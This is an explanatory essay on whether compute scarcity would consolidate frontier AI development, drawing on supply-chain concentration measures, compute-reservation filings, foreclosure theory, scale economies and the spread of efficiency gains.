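# Compute scarcity and the number of frontier AI developers

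## What compute scarcity is and how concentration is measured

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Compute is scarce when developers cannot get as much as they want at prevailing prices, or can get it only at sharply higher ones. Accelerators and the data centers that house them have been in short supply, and they could become scarcer. Scarcity matters most to frontier developers, the organizations that train general-purpose models at or close to the best capability of the day, because they need so much compute and their needs grow so fast.

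Whether compute scarcity would cause consolidation is a separate question from whether consolidation would be desirable, and evidence about chip prices bears only on the first. Consolidation here means a fall in the number of independent frontier developers or a rise in the share held by the largest. Scarcity might push out smaller laboratories and the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If only three or four developers remained, they might find it easier to slow down and take care, but a few companies and governments might also gain power that nobody could check.

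### What developers do with compute

The familiar uses of compute are training, in which a developer adjusts a model's parameters on large amounts of data, and inference, in which the finished model answers users. Developers also use a great deal of compute before the training run that produces a released model, to run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release.

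Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate how much three companies' final training runs contributed to their spending on research and development compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million over periods of about a year, according to their IPO filings. The final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The error bars are wide, and a single video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's training total. The shares also measure spending rather than calculations performed, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Still, final runs were a minority of spending at all three companies, despite their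 very different sizes. The cost of the last training run is therefore far below the cost of working at the frontier, and a developer short of compute can cut experiments before it has to give up its next model.

AI developers use the same chips to serve customers and to do research. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. When compute runs short, a developer in Anthropic's position has to choose between serving current customers, whose payments fund the chips, and doing research on the models that will attract new ones.

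### From the chip factory to the developer

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and other firms design accelerators. Factories print the designs onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Factories in Taiwan do 92 percent of this leading-edge work. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. A manufacturer then joins the processor and memory into one working part, a step called advanced packaging. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 percent of this packaging. These shares come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the supply chain from minerals to models.

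The finished chips go into servers in data centers, which need electricity. Power is a different kind of bottleneck because no single firm controls the supply. Akimitsu reports that a typical new generator in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two years in 2008. Installing the hardware also takes time. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it began earning income from its hardware about three months after delivery, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

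A developer gets compute by owning it, receiving it from a parent company or renting it. Developers rent mainly from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data center owners, which include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. (Meta is also a hyperscaler, but it has built mainly for itself.) Smaller companies that mainly rent out accelerators, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. Renting at this scale can involve large commitments in advance. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases and must pay much of that even if its customers use little. A newcomer with money may find that others have already booked the capacity. Rationing means allocating compute by contract, relationship, priority or government order instead of by price alone, and some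 of it happens even in ordinary years.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. It runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, for which the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture. For this market it is about 3.8, because two firms are larger than the others and the market is therefore slightly more concentrated than one with four equal firms.

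US agencies call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the equivalent of about 5.6 equal firms. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, they presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves a market above that threshold and raises the index by more than 100 points. Six equal firms score 1,667 and five score 2,000, so if frontier AI had six equal developers, losing one would be enough to cross the threshold. But the presumption applies only to mergers, so the agencies have no deal to block if a developer quits because it has run out of compute.

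They can also count significant competitors instead of computing the index. The Department of Justice recommends this when a wide gap separates the main competitors from smaller rivals, or when shares are hard to measure. Both conditions largely hold in frontier AI.

Akimitsu measures each layer of the supply chain on the same index. The last column below is 10,000 divided by his figure for that layer.

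| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | top firm, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
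| Producers of frontier models | not given | about 490 | 20.4 |

Concentration rises steeply toward the physical inputs, and the figures in the upper rows are the reliable ones. Akimitsu squares only the shares of named firms and treats the rest as split among many tiny ones, so packaging, where one firm holds 90 percent, scores 90², or 8,100. If a single rival held the remaining 10 percent, the score would be 8,200, a difference too small to matter.

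The lower rows are much less reliable. The figure for model use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and it leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which is why Akimitsu labels it a proxy. The cloud figure measures revenue from cloud services in general, so it misses chips that a company keeps for its own use. The index for producers rests on a database that lists 164 "frontier" models for 2025 alone, far more than most people would call frontier. Its equivalent of twenty equal producers therefore doesn't fairly represent the group of organizations close to the best capability of the day, and Akimitsu's conclusion that the model layer is competitive is weakly supported.

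Measured concentration also depends on the unit, since a field with many firms can still be concentrated in a few countries. When Akimitsu groups the producers by country, the index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares, because nearly all the producers are American or Chinese.

### Three ways for compute to run short

Scarcity can come from demand that grows faster than supply, a sudden loss of supply, or a law that bars some buyers, and each harms different developers.

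Compute scarcity usually comes from growth in demand. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is very fast for a physical industry, but demand appears to be growing faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of how many tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, the world's chips could serve. They estimate that supply grows three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, but warn that the two are hard to compare directly. Prices rise when demand outpaces supply, and the hourly price of a GPU rose by roughly 30 percent in 2026 by May. This first affects developers that rent at short notice and those whose revenue has not kept pace. A developer that owns its chips, or signed a long contract at the old price,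 can go on as before until it needs more.

A sudden loss of supply works differently, and Akimitsu has a neat way of showing why. Write $\theta$ for the share of a product's cost that one input accounts for. If the input's price rises by 1 percent, the cost of the product rises by about $\theta$ percent:

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p} = \theta$$

where $C$ is the product's unit cost and $p$ the price of the input. Take gallium, a metal of which China produces 99 percent. Suppose, to have a number, that it makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. Doubling its price would then add a tenth of a percent to that cost, which nobody would notice. Without any gallium, though, there is no chip at any price. Akimitsu concludes that the danger in such a bottleneck is losing the input, not paying more for it. He makes the argument about minerals, and it carries over to memory and packaging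 only in part, since those are a real share of what an accelerator costs. The half about lost supply carries over completely. An earthquake or a blockade that stopped TSMC's packaging lines would stop most of the world's accelerators, and rival chips would offer little escape. A developer that moves from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs changes the designer but still depends on the same three memory makers and, for the most part, on the same packaging lines. Chinese developers running on Huawei's chips are a partial exception.

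Chips already in data centers would keep working after such a shock, but the world's stock of AI compute would stop growing. Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled in 2025. If that pace would otherwise have continued, a year without new chips would leave the world with a third of the compute it had expected. Every developer would be affected, but those still waiting for a large order would be in the worst position, and whoever already had the most running chips, either owned or on leases with years left, would be in the best.

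Unlike a halted factory, a legal restriction makes compute scarce only for the buyers it targets. US export controls bar Chinese buyers from the most powerful American accelerators, and Nvidia and AMD have designed weaker versions that they can legally sell. Money is of limited help to a developer subject to such a restriction. Other buyers may even benefit slightly, since more chips are left for them.

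### Owning compute, using it and producing models

"Consolidation of AI" can mean consolidation among the companies that own compute, the companies that use it or the companies that produce frontier models. One of these groups can shrink while the others stay the same size.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Companies that own chips do not always use them themselves, either. Google rents out a large part of its compute and uses more for its other products, leaving the rest for its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Amazon and Microsoft own enormous numbers of chips, but their in-house laboratories appear to be well behind Google's. SpaceX develops its own models and, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*,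 also rents compute to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

A company can also use a lot of compute without being at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably accounted for less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The rest goes to smaller developers, running open-weight models, and other uses such as systems that choose advertisements. Compute use could therefore consolidate as the leaders take over compute from advertising and video tools, while the number of frontier developers stays the same.

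Comparing these fleets requires a common unit, because the chips differ. Epoch AI converts each fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that could nominally perform as many 8-bit operations per second. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. It is also not always clear which chips to count as used by a developer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, on machines that the developer may be unable to switch to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that including or excluding this compute changes the two developers' totals by about 10 to 25 percent.

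Several of the companies that rent chips to AI developers also compete with them. Such a company could use its control of this essential input against a rival by refusing to renew the rival's contract, or by renewing it on worse terms, which economists call foreclosure. Ownership figures do not capture this risk, because the field might lose a frontier developer without any chips changing owner.

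## The case that scarcity would leave fewer developers

The argument that compute scarcity would cause consolidation is that shortages would fall mainly on small developers, which cannot lose much compute before they have to stop training frontier models. Large developers hold contracts for future supply and can raise money more cheaply, and some belong to the companies that own the chips. They can also spread the cost of a model over more customers, and they have more revenue to put into the next one.

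### Six developers and a 30 percent shortage

An example with invented numbers shows which parts of this argument matter. Suppose six developers hold 100 units of compute, divided 30, 25, 20, 10, 8 and 7. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of their holdings is 2,138, equivalent to about 4.7 equal firms. If a frontier training run needs 8 units, five of the six can do one. Now suppose the supply of compute falls by 30 percent.

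If everyone loses 30 percent, the holdings fall to 21, 17.5, 14, 7, 5.6 and 4.9 units, and only three developers still have the 8 units they need. The index stays at 2,138 because everyone's share is unchanged, so it doesn't show the loss of two frontier developers.

Suppose instead that the three largest developers have contracts entitling them to all the remaining supply, in proportion to what they held before. They get 28, 23.3 and 18.7 units, so each loses less than 7 percent, and the other three get nothing. The index rises to about 3,422, equivalent to 2.9 firms of equal size.

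The result changes if a developer needs a quarter of the leader's compute to compete, rather than a fixed amount. Before the shortage, the leader has 30 units, so the minimum is 7.5, and the same five developers meet it. After a proportional cut, the leader has 21 units and the minimum falls to 5.25. The fifth developer has 5.6, so all five are still viable.

| How the shortage falls | What a developer needs | Viable developers | HHI of holdings |
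|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 8 units, or a quarter of the leader's | 5 | 2,138 |
| Everyone loses 30% | 8 units | 3 | 2,138 |
| Contracts give the top three everything | 8 units | 3 | 3,422 |
| Everyone loses 30% | a quarter of the leader's | 5 | 2,138 |
| Top three lose 20%, the others 60% | a quarter of the leader's | 3 | 2,584 |

So a shortage reduces the number of developers if the cuts fall unequally or if competing takes some absolute amount of compute. The last row shows that unequal cuts are enough on their own. If neither condition holds, all the developers stay and train smaller models.

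The example's figure of three survivors means little in itself because it depends on the assumption that a run needs 8 units, a threshold the fifth developer only just meets. A proportional cut would remove one of the six developers if a run needed 5 units, and none if it needed 4.

A rise in the requirement can have the same effect as a fall in supply. If holdings stayed the same and the requirement rose from 8 units to 11.5, the same three developers would be left. This is closer to what has happened in AI, where the stock of chips has grown very fast but developers' needs have grown faster.

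### Reserving compute years ahead

Contracts are the clearest reason to expect a shortage to cut some developers' compute more than others'. A developer that reserves compute agrees to pay for capacity to be delivered later, and the supplier can no longer promise that capacity to anyone else. If the developer prepays part of the price, the supplier can spend that money on chips. In a shortage, suppliers fill existing orders first, and everyone else competes for what is left.

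Anthropic's stock market listing filings show how large these reservations have become. In an amended filing of November 2, 2026, the company reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion.

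The November 2 total is easy to misread without its payment schedule, which appears in Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). About $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total is in agreements that a party can terminate or that depend on suppliers first securing financing, sites or permits. But the total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

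The firmest commitments are minimum payments that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. In *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Sean (2026) counts at least $121.3 billion owed to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. These dollar figures don't translate directly into a number of accelerators or a share of world supply.

Reserving on this scale is a bet on future demand. The $69.8 billion due within a year is slightly more than a year of revenue at the rate of Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, when it took in $17.0 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) recounts how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the dilemma in late 2025. The company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. If it reserves too little, customers may go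 to competitors, and if it reserves too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic scenario, near the 10th percentile of growth.

A small developer faces the same uncertainty with less to fall back on, so a supplier has more reason to doubt its promise to pay. This matters because a landlord often needs that promise to finance construction. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, explains that the tenant's promise to pay lets other companies finance the capacity. A landlord whose lenders doubt the tenant may not be able to build at all.

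The argument that large buyers squeeze out smaller rivals is weaker when a reservation leads someone to build a data center that would not otherwise exist, because that capacity was not taken from anyone. How much a reservation takes from rivals depends on the bottleneck. Factories can't add much memory or advanced packaging capacity within a year, so in that time a large order mostly delays other buyers' orders, but over five years it may pay for a new factory.

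Reservations also protect their holders less than the totals suggest. Despite its long contracts, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, at a much higher price. SpaceX also supplies some of its capacity under agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put these agreements at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and noted that SpaceX could end them before the planned replacement capacity arrives.

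### Cheaper money for some

A developer pays for chips years before most of the revenue comes in, so the price of money is part of the price of compute. Suppose two companies each borrow $10 billion for the same cluster of accelerators and repay it in equal yearly installments over five years. At 5 percent interest the installment is $2.31 billion, and at 12 percent it is $2.77 billion. The weaker borrower pays 20 percent more for identical chips. (The rates are only an illustration.)

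In late 2026 some companies were struggling to raise the money at all. Ma (2026) reported in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* that hyperscalers planned to invest about $800 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. A large European bank was close to the limit of what it could lend the sector. Bank of America's analysts still found ample capital for companies with investment-grade credit ratings and for projects with a supplier's backing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that demand from neoclouds was "off the charts" but that capital was scarce. Meta said it planned a $95 billion share sale to raise money before other companies absorbed what was available, in effect reserving capital as companies reserve chips.

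If neoclouds can't raise enough capital, small developers would be hurt indirectly. Neoclouds are the main suppliers of compute that don't usually train competing models. If they can't finance new data centers, more of the capacity for rent will belong to small developers' competitors.

But whether a developer can raise money depends on more than its size. OpenAI cut the target of its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, after securing about $11 billion. The rating agency S&P Global lowered its credit outlook on Meta to negative. Meanwhile, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Expensive capital favors companies with a profitable business or rich backers, so a large developer that depends on new investors might drop out while a smaller one owned by a profitable company survives.

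### Suppliers that are also competitors

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all rent compute to Anthropic and also develop their own models. In its October filing, Anthropic acknowledged that its three main cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It added that they might learn from its orders how its business runs. In its own listing documents, SpaceX described using its data centers to train its Grok 5 model while renting "select" capacity to outside customers (quoted in Willison, 2026).

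Economists have long had reason to doubt that suppliers would engage in foreclosure. A company that controls an input can already charge buyers most of what they earn from it, so it seems to gain nothing by driving one of them out.

Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, whose 2007 work is the basis of Akimitsu's account of foreclosure, answered that the supplier has trouble getting that price. Once it has sold to one buyer, it can profit by selling to a second. The two buyers then compete and push their own prices down. The first buyer expects this and won't pay much. A supplier that owns one buyer and refuses to sell to the other avoids this problem, because it keeps the profit that competition would have eroded.

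Scarcity strengthens a cloud owner's motive to withhold compute from rival AI developers. An owner with idle machines can rent them to a rival and still give its own laboratory all the compute it wants. When the machines are full, every accelerator it rents out is one its laboratory can't use, so it has to compare the rent with what the laboratory could earn from the same chips, including from customers who would leave the weakened rival. Scarcity also removes the rival's usual defense, which is to switch to another cloud. The cloud market as a whole is only moderately concentrated, but that does little to help a developer if every provider is full.

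A refusal would hurt differently from a price rise. Akimitsu could dismiss price rises for gallium because it accounts for almost none of a chip's cost, but compute is a large share of a developer's costs. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The company made a small operating loss in that period, so this was about 53 percent of its operating costs. By Akimitsu's formula, a 10 percent rise in the price of all its compute would raise its operating costs by about 5 percent.

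High prices seriously harm AI developers, so the contrast with lost supply is weaker than it is for gallium, but it still exists. A developer facing a higher price can raise its own prices, borrow, or run fewer experiments. None of these would let a developer keep training if it lost its machines when the market had no spare capacity, however much money it had. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to find replacement machines.

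In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to chart relationships among about 9,700 organizations. They note that a few actors who control concentrated resources can set terms of access and limit entry, but they give this as a reason for making the map, not as a finding from it. Their documents also leave out private deals, where one would expect to find evidence of worse terms.

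The public record does show hyperscalers supplying a rival on an enormous scale. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic and buy its models, so they would lose several kinds of income by cutting it off. Anthropic has also made itself harder to foreclose. Over what it calls "years of significant investment," it built software that spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also begun leasing its own data centers, with $125.2 billion of rent over five years. A small developer has much less protection if no cloud owner has a stake in it and it can't afford to support four kinds of chip, so foreclosure is a more plausible threat to the fifth or tenth developer than to Anthropic.

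### How much compute a competitor needs

Even if every developer lost the same share of its compute, some would fall below the minimum needed to train a frontier model. The best-known estimate of how high that minimum might rise is a 2024 extrapolation by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra. The most expensive models of 2023 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. According to Princeton's (2025) summary of the extrapolation, a model could cost $10 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion by 2030 if the trend continued.

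The second figure is more than the hyperscalers together planned to invest in 2026, and very few organizations could pay it. But it is an old extrapolation. Its main weakness, which appears in the same summary, is that the returns might no longer justify the investment if larger models began to disappoint, and developers would then spend less.

The final training run is also only a minority of a developer's research spending. If the proportions that Denain and Wu estimated held at larger scale, a developer that needed a $1 billion final run would need a research budget of roughly $4 billion to $10 billion. The threshold is therefore higher than the price of a single run, but also more flexible, since a developer can cut back on experiments for a while.

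The threshold may be relative rather than absolute, because customers compare models with one another. If every developer's next run were 30 percent smaller, every new model would be a little worse than planned, but their ranking might not change.

The best reply is that new models also compete with old ones. Models trained before a shortage stay on the market, and anyone can keep running the open-weight ones. A developer with a smaller training run still has to beat last year's best model, and a shortage does not lower that standard. This would be a nuisance for the largest developers, but it might end frontier work for a developer that could barely match the old frontier with its old compute. The faster training becomes more efficient, the easier the standard is to meet.

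### Economies of scale and scope

Korinek and Vipra give the most careful economic case for concentration, and it doesn't depend on a shortage. An earlier version of their paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, sets out the central point: training a model has a high fixed cost, and serving one more user costs very little. If $F$ is the fixed cost, $c$ the cost of serving one more unit and $q$ the number of units sold, the average cost is

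$$AC(q) = \frac{F}{q} + c$$

which falls as $q$ grows. Suppose that two developers each spend $10 billion on a model and that each unit costs $1 to serve. The one that sells 50 billion units has an average cost of $1.20, and the one that sells 5 billion has an average cost of $3. If the large developer charges $1.20, the small one loses $1.80 on every unit.

Scarcity widens the gap because both training and serving use compute. If compute were the only cost and its price doubled, the two average costs would rise from $1.20 and $3 to $2.40 and $6, and the gap would grow from $1.80 to $3.60. A uniform price rise can therefore hurt the smaller seller more.

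Economies of scope exist when one company can make two products for less than it would cost two companies to make one each. A general-purpose model can provide them because its owner can adapt it for programming, search or customer service without training another from scratch. The same staff, data and chips can serve all of these, so a company with many products can justify a larger model than a specialist can.

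Korinek and Vipra (2024) conclude in *Concentrating Intelligence* that these economies "may create a tendency towards greater market concentration in the future." They see two dangers for competition. One is tipping, in which a leader's advantage reinforces itself until the market moves to a single supplier. The other is vertical integration, in which companies at one stage of production join with companies at another, as when a cloud provider builds its own models.

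Korinek and Vipra wrote "may" cautiously because the market had changed since their own earlier forecast. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a market with one clear leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. By November 2024, models from 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. They took xAI's rise as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough.

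That evidence is strong against the idea that scale economies alone produce a monopoly, but it is less informative about a shortage. xAI could buy accelerators quickly once it had the money, but a newcomer might not be able to if earlier customers had reserved the next two years' supply.

Competition can also lead to consolidation. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra described prices as close to Bertrand competition, the textbook case in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price covers only the cost of serving one more unit. That leaves nothing to pay for training. Developers can stay in business for as long as investors or a parent company cover that cost, and those without such support have to leave the market.

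By 2026 this was no longer true of Anthropic. According to Kahn, the company spent $2.4 billion serving its customers' requests in the first half of the year, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. So Anthropic did have the low serving costs that the scale argument relies on, but it charged far more than those costs. Such prices help the leader pay for its next model, but they also leave room for a smaller rival to charge less and survive.

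### From compute to revenue and back

The other mechanisms would matter less if a developer that fell behind could easily catch up. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a cumulative advantage that makes catching up harder. Compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers finances the next generation of infrastructure.

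Anthropic fits this description. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure. A year later, its revenue was about 14 times as high, while its compute costs, judging by Zinner's ratios, had grown only about fourfold. Anthropic had needed investors to pay for half its compute, but it could now cover all of it from sales, with money left for other costs.

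But a loop of this kind doesn't always widen the gap between developers. Suppose that revenue grows with compute as $R = kC^{\beta}$ and that each developer spends the same fraction of its revenue on its next round of compute. If two developers start with $C_1$ and $C_2$ and pay the same price, the ratio between them in the next round is

$$\frac{C_1'}{C_2'} = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{\beta}$$

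The leader's compute advantage grows if $\beta$ is above 1, meaning that doubling compute more than doubles revenue. If $\beta$ is below 1, the smaller developer catches up. For a leader that starts with four times its rival's compute, a $\beta$ of 1.2 raises the ratio to 5.3 after one round and 7.4 after two, while a $\beta$ of 0.8 lowers it to 3.0 and then 2.4.

The price of compute cancels out of the formula because both developers pay it. In this simple model, a shortage that raises the price equally for everyone slows both developers but doesn't change the ratio. It helps the leader only if the smaller developer has to pay more or can't buy compute at all, so the argument again depends on unequal allocation. Outside funding can also break the loop, as it did for xAI.

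Anthropic's figures show that the link between compute and customers is loose. The company's revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third, even as it bought billions of dollars of extra compute. Mowshowitz attributed much of the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', in particular OpenAI's new Astra. $\beta$ can't be estimated from these figures, because demand for AI was growing for everyone and Anthropic's models improved for reasons besides compute.

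## The case that smaller developers would survive

A compute shortage reduces the number of frontier developers only if it cuts their compute unequally or if frontier work requires some fixed amount of compute. People who expect smaller developers to survive doubt both conditions. They expect better methods to keep reducing the compute needed to train and run a good model, and new cloud companies, volunteers and governments to supply compute that the largest developers have not reserved. But much of the evidence for survival is about companies staying in business, which they can do long after they stop training frontier models.

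### A slower frontier

When the leaders run short of compute too, their next models improve less, and a smaller developer has less to match. Scarcity might also force companies to focus, as tight capital does, and perhaps produce breakthroughs, as Albergotti (2026) expects in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*. He wrote that frontier laboratories feared they had bought too little compute, and that OpenAI had shut down its video generator, Sora, to free some for other work. But this is an opinion column, and its one example is a large developer. The example may not carry over to a company with a single model, because OpenAI could drop a product and still keep its main models.

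Small developers have more reason to take risks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that a failed training run costs the leaders many times more, so they tend to stick with proven methods, while developers short of compute try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. But testing ideas also takes compute, and the leaders have more of it and pay their researchers better. Modern language models built on the Transformer (the design nearly all of them use) and reasoning models both came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore doubts that small developers will out-invent large ones.

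### How efficiency gains spread

A small developer can benefit from better methods without inventing any. Algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, has improved quickly. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to better algorithms and cheaper hardware. They distinguish an access effect, in which more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which every developer, including the leader, can reach a higher level on the same budget.

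Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute a year and a follower has 10, and efficiency quadruples every year. A model that takes 100 units today will take 25 in a year and about 6 in two years, so the follower can match today's best model after about 20 months. But the leader uses the new methods too. The table shows how much compute each developer would have needed in year 0 to get the same results. A model's error rate is assumed to be one divided by the square root of that amount.

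| Year | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Leader's error rate | Follower's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 31.6% |
| 1 | 400 | 40 | 5.0% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 160 | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 6,400 | 640 | 1.3% | 4.0% |

The leader has ten times the follower's effective compute throughout, yet the gap in their error rates shrinks from about 22 percentage points to less than 3. Whether the follower has caught up depends on the work. For short answers to routine questions, the two models may be nearly interchangeable by year 3. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling: the leader gains little from further improvement, and others catch up. But in a 50-step job where any error ruins the result, the leader's model would succeed 53 percent of the time and the follower's only 13 percent. Small advantages also matter in contests such as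 trading and litigation, where most of the reward goes to whoever has the better model.

Efficiency gains also help with the problem that new models have to compete with old ones. A developer that lost 30 percent of its compute while efficiency quadrupled could still train a model with 2.8 times the effective compute of its last one. It would have to lose 75 percent to end up where it started. (A long shortage would probably slow the gains themselves, because developers find better methods by running experiments.)

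How far a follower lags in time is a separate matter. If the leader has $R$ times the follower's compute, efficiency grows by a factor of $a$ each year and both developers' compute grows by a factor of $g$, the follower matches a given leading model after

$$T = \frac{\ln R}{\ln (a g)}$$

years. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. With a tenfold gap and efficiency still quadrupling, the lag is about 9 months. If a shortage stopped all growth in compute, it would be 20 months. The follower would wait more than twice as long to match any particular model, even though the gap between the two companies' current models had not changed.

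The actual lag has been shorter. In the first half of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months, which under this formula implies a compute gap of less than threefold. Yet Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, both of which release open-weight models. Total spending is an imperfect guide to the size of training runs, and benchmarks may overstate the followers' capabilities. The followers may also be benefiting from more than the leaders' published methods.

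### Copying, and methods that favor scale

Epoch AI considers how a follower could borrow from a leader by reconstructing its methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders also copy followers, especially when followers publish their work, so copying does not reliably narrow the gap.

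Smaller developers can also make up for having less compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This favors followers, since a leader has no stronger model to learn from. The evidence on how much it helps is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of several methods its developers used. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can make up for a severalfold gap in compute but not a tenfold one. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, which a leader can keep to itself or restrict to chosen customers. A leader without enough chips to serve the public has an extra reason to do so.

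Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that everyone benefits equally from better methods. They acknowledge that large developers keep some methods secret and have raised their spending faster than others, both of which favor the leader. Later measurements also raise doubt about whether a method that saves compute for a large developer saves as much for a small one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a four- or fivefold yearly gain in efficiency, depending on which of Meta's Llama models serve as the reference, with a wide margin of error. The paper assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, because there was too little data to test this.

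In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether efficiency gains depend on scale. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small model, one at a time and together, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They attribute 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scale.

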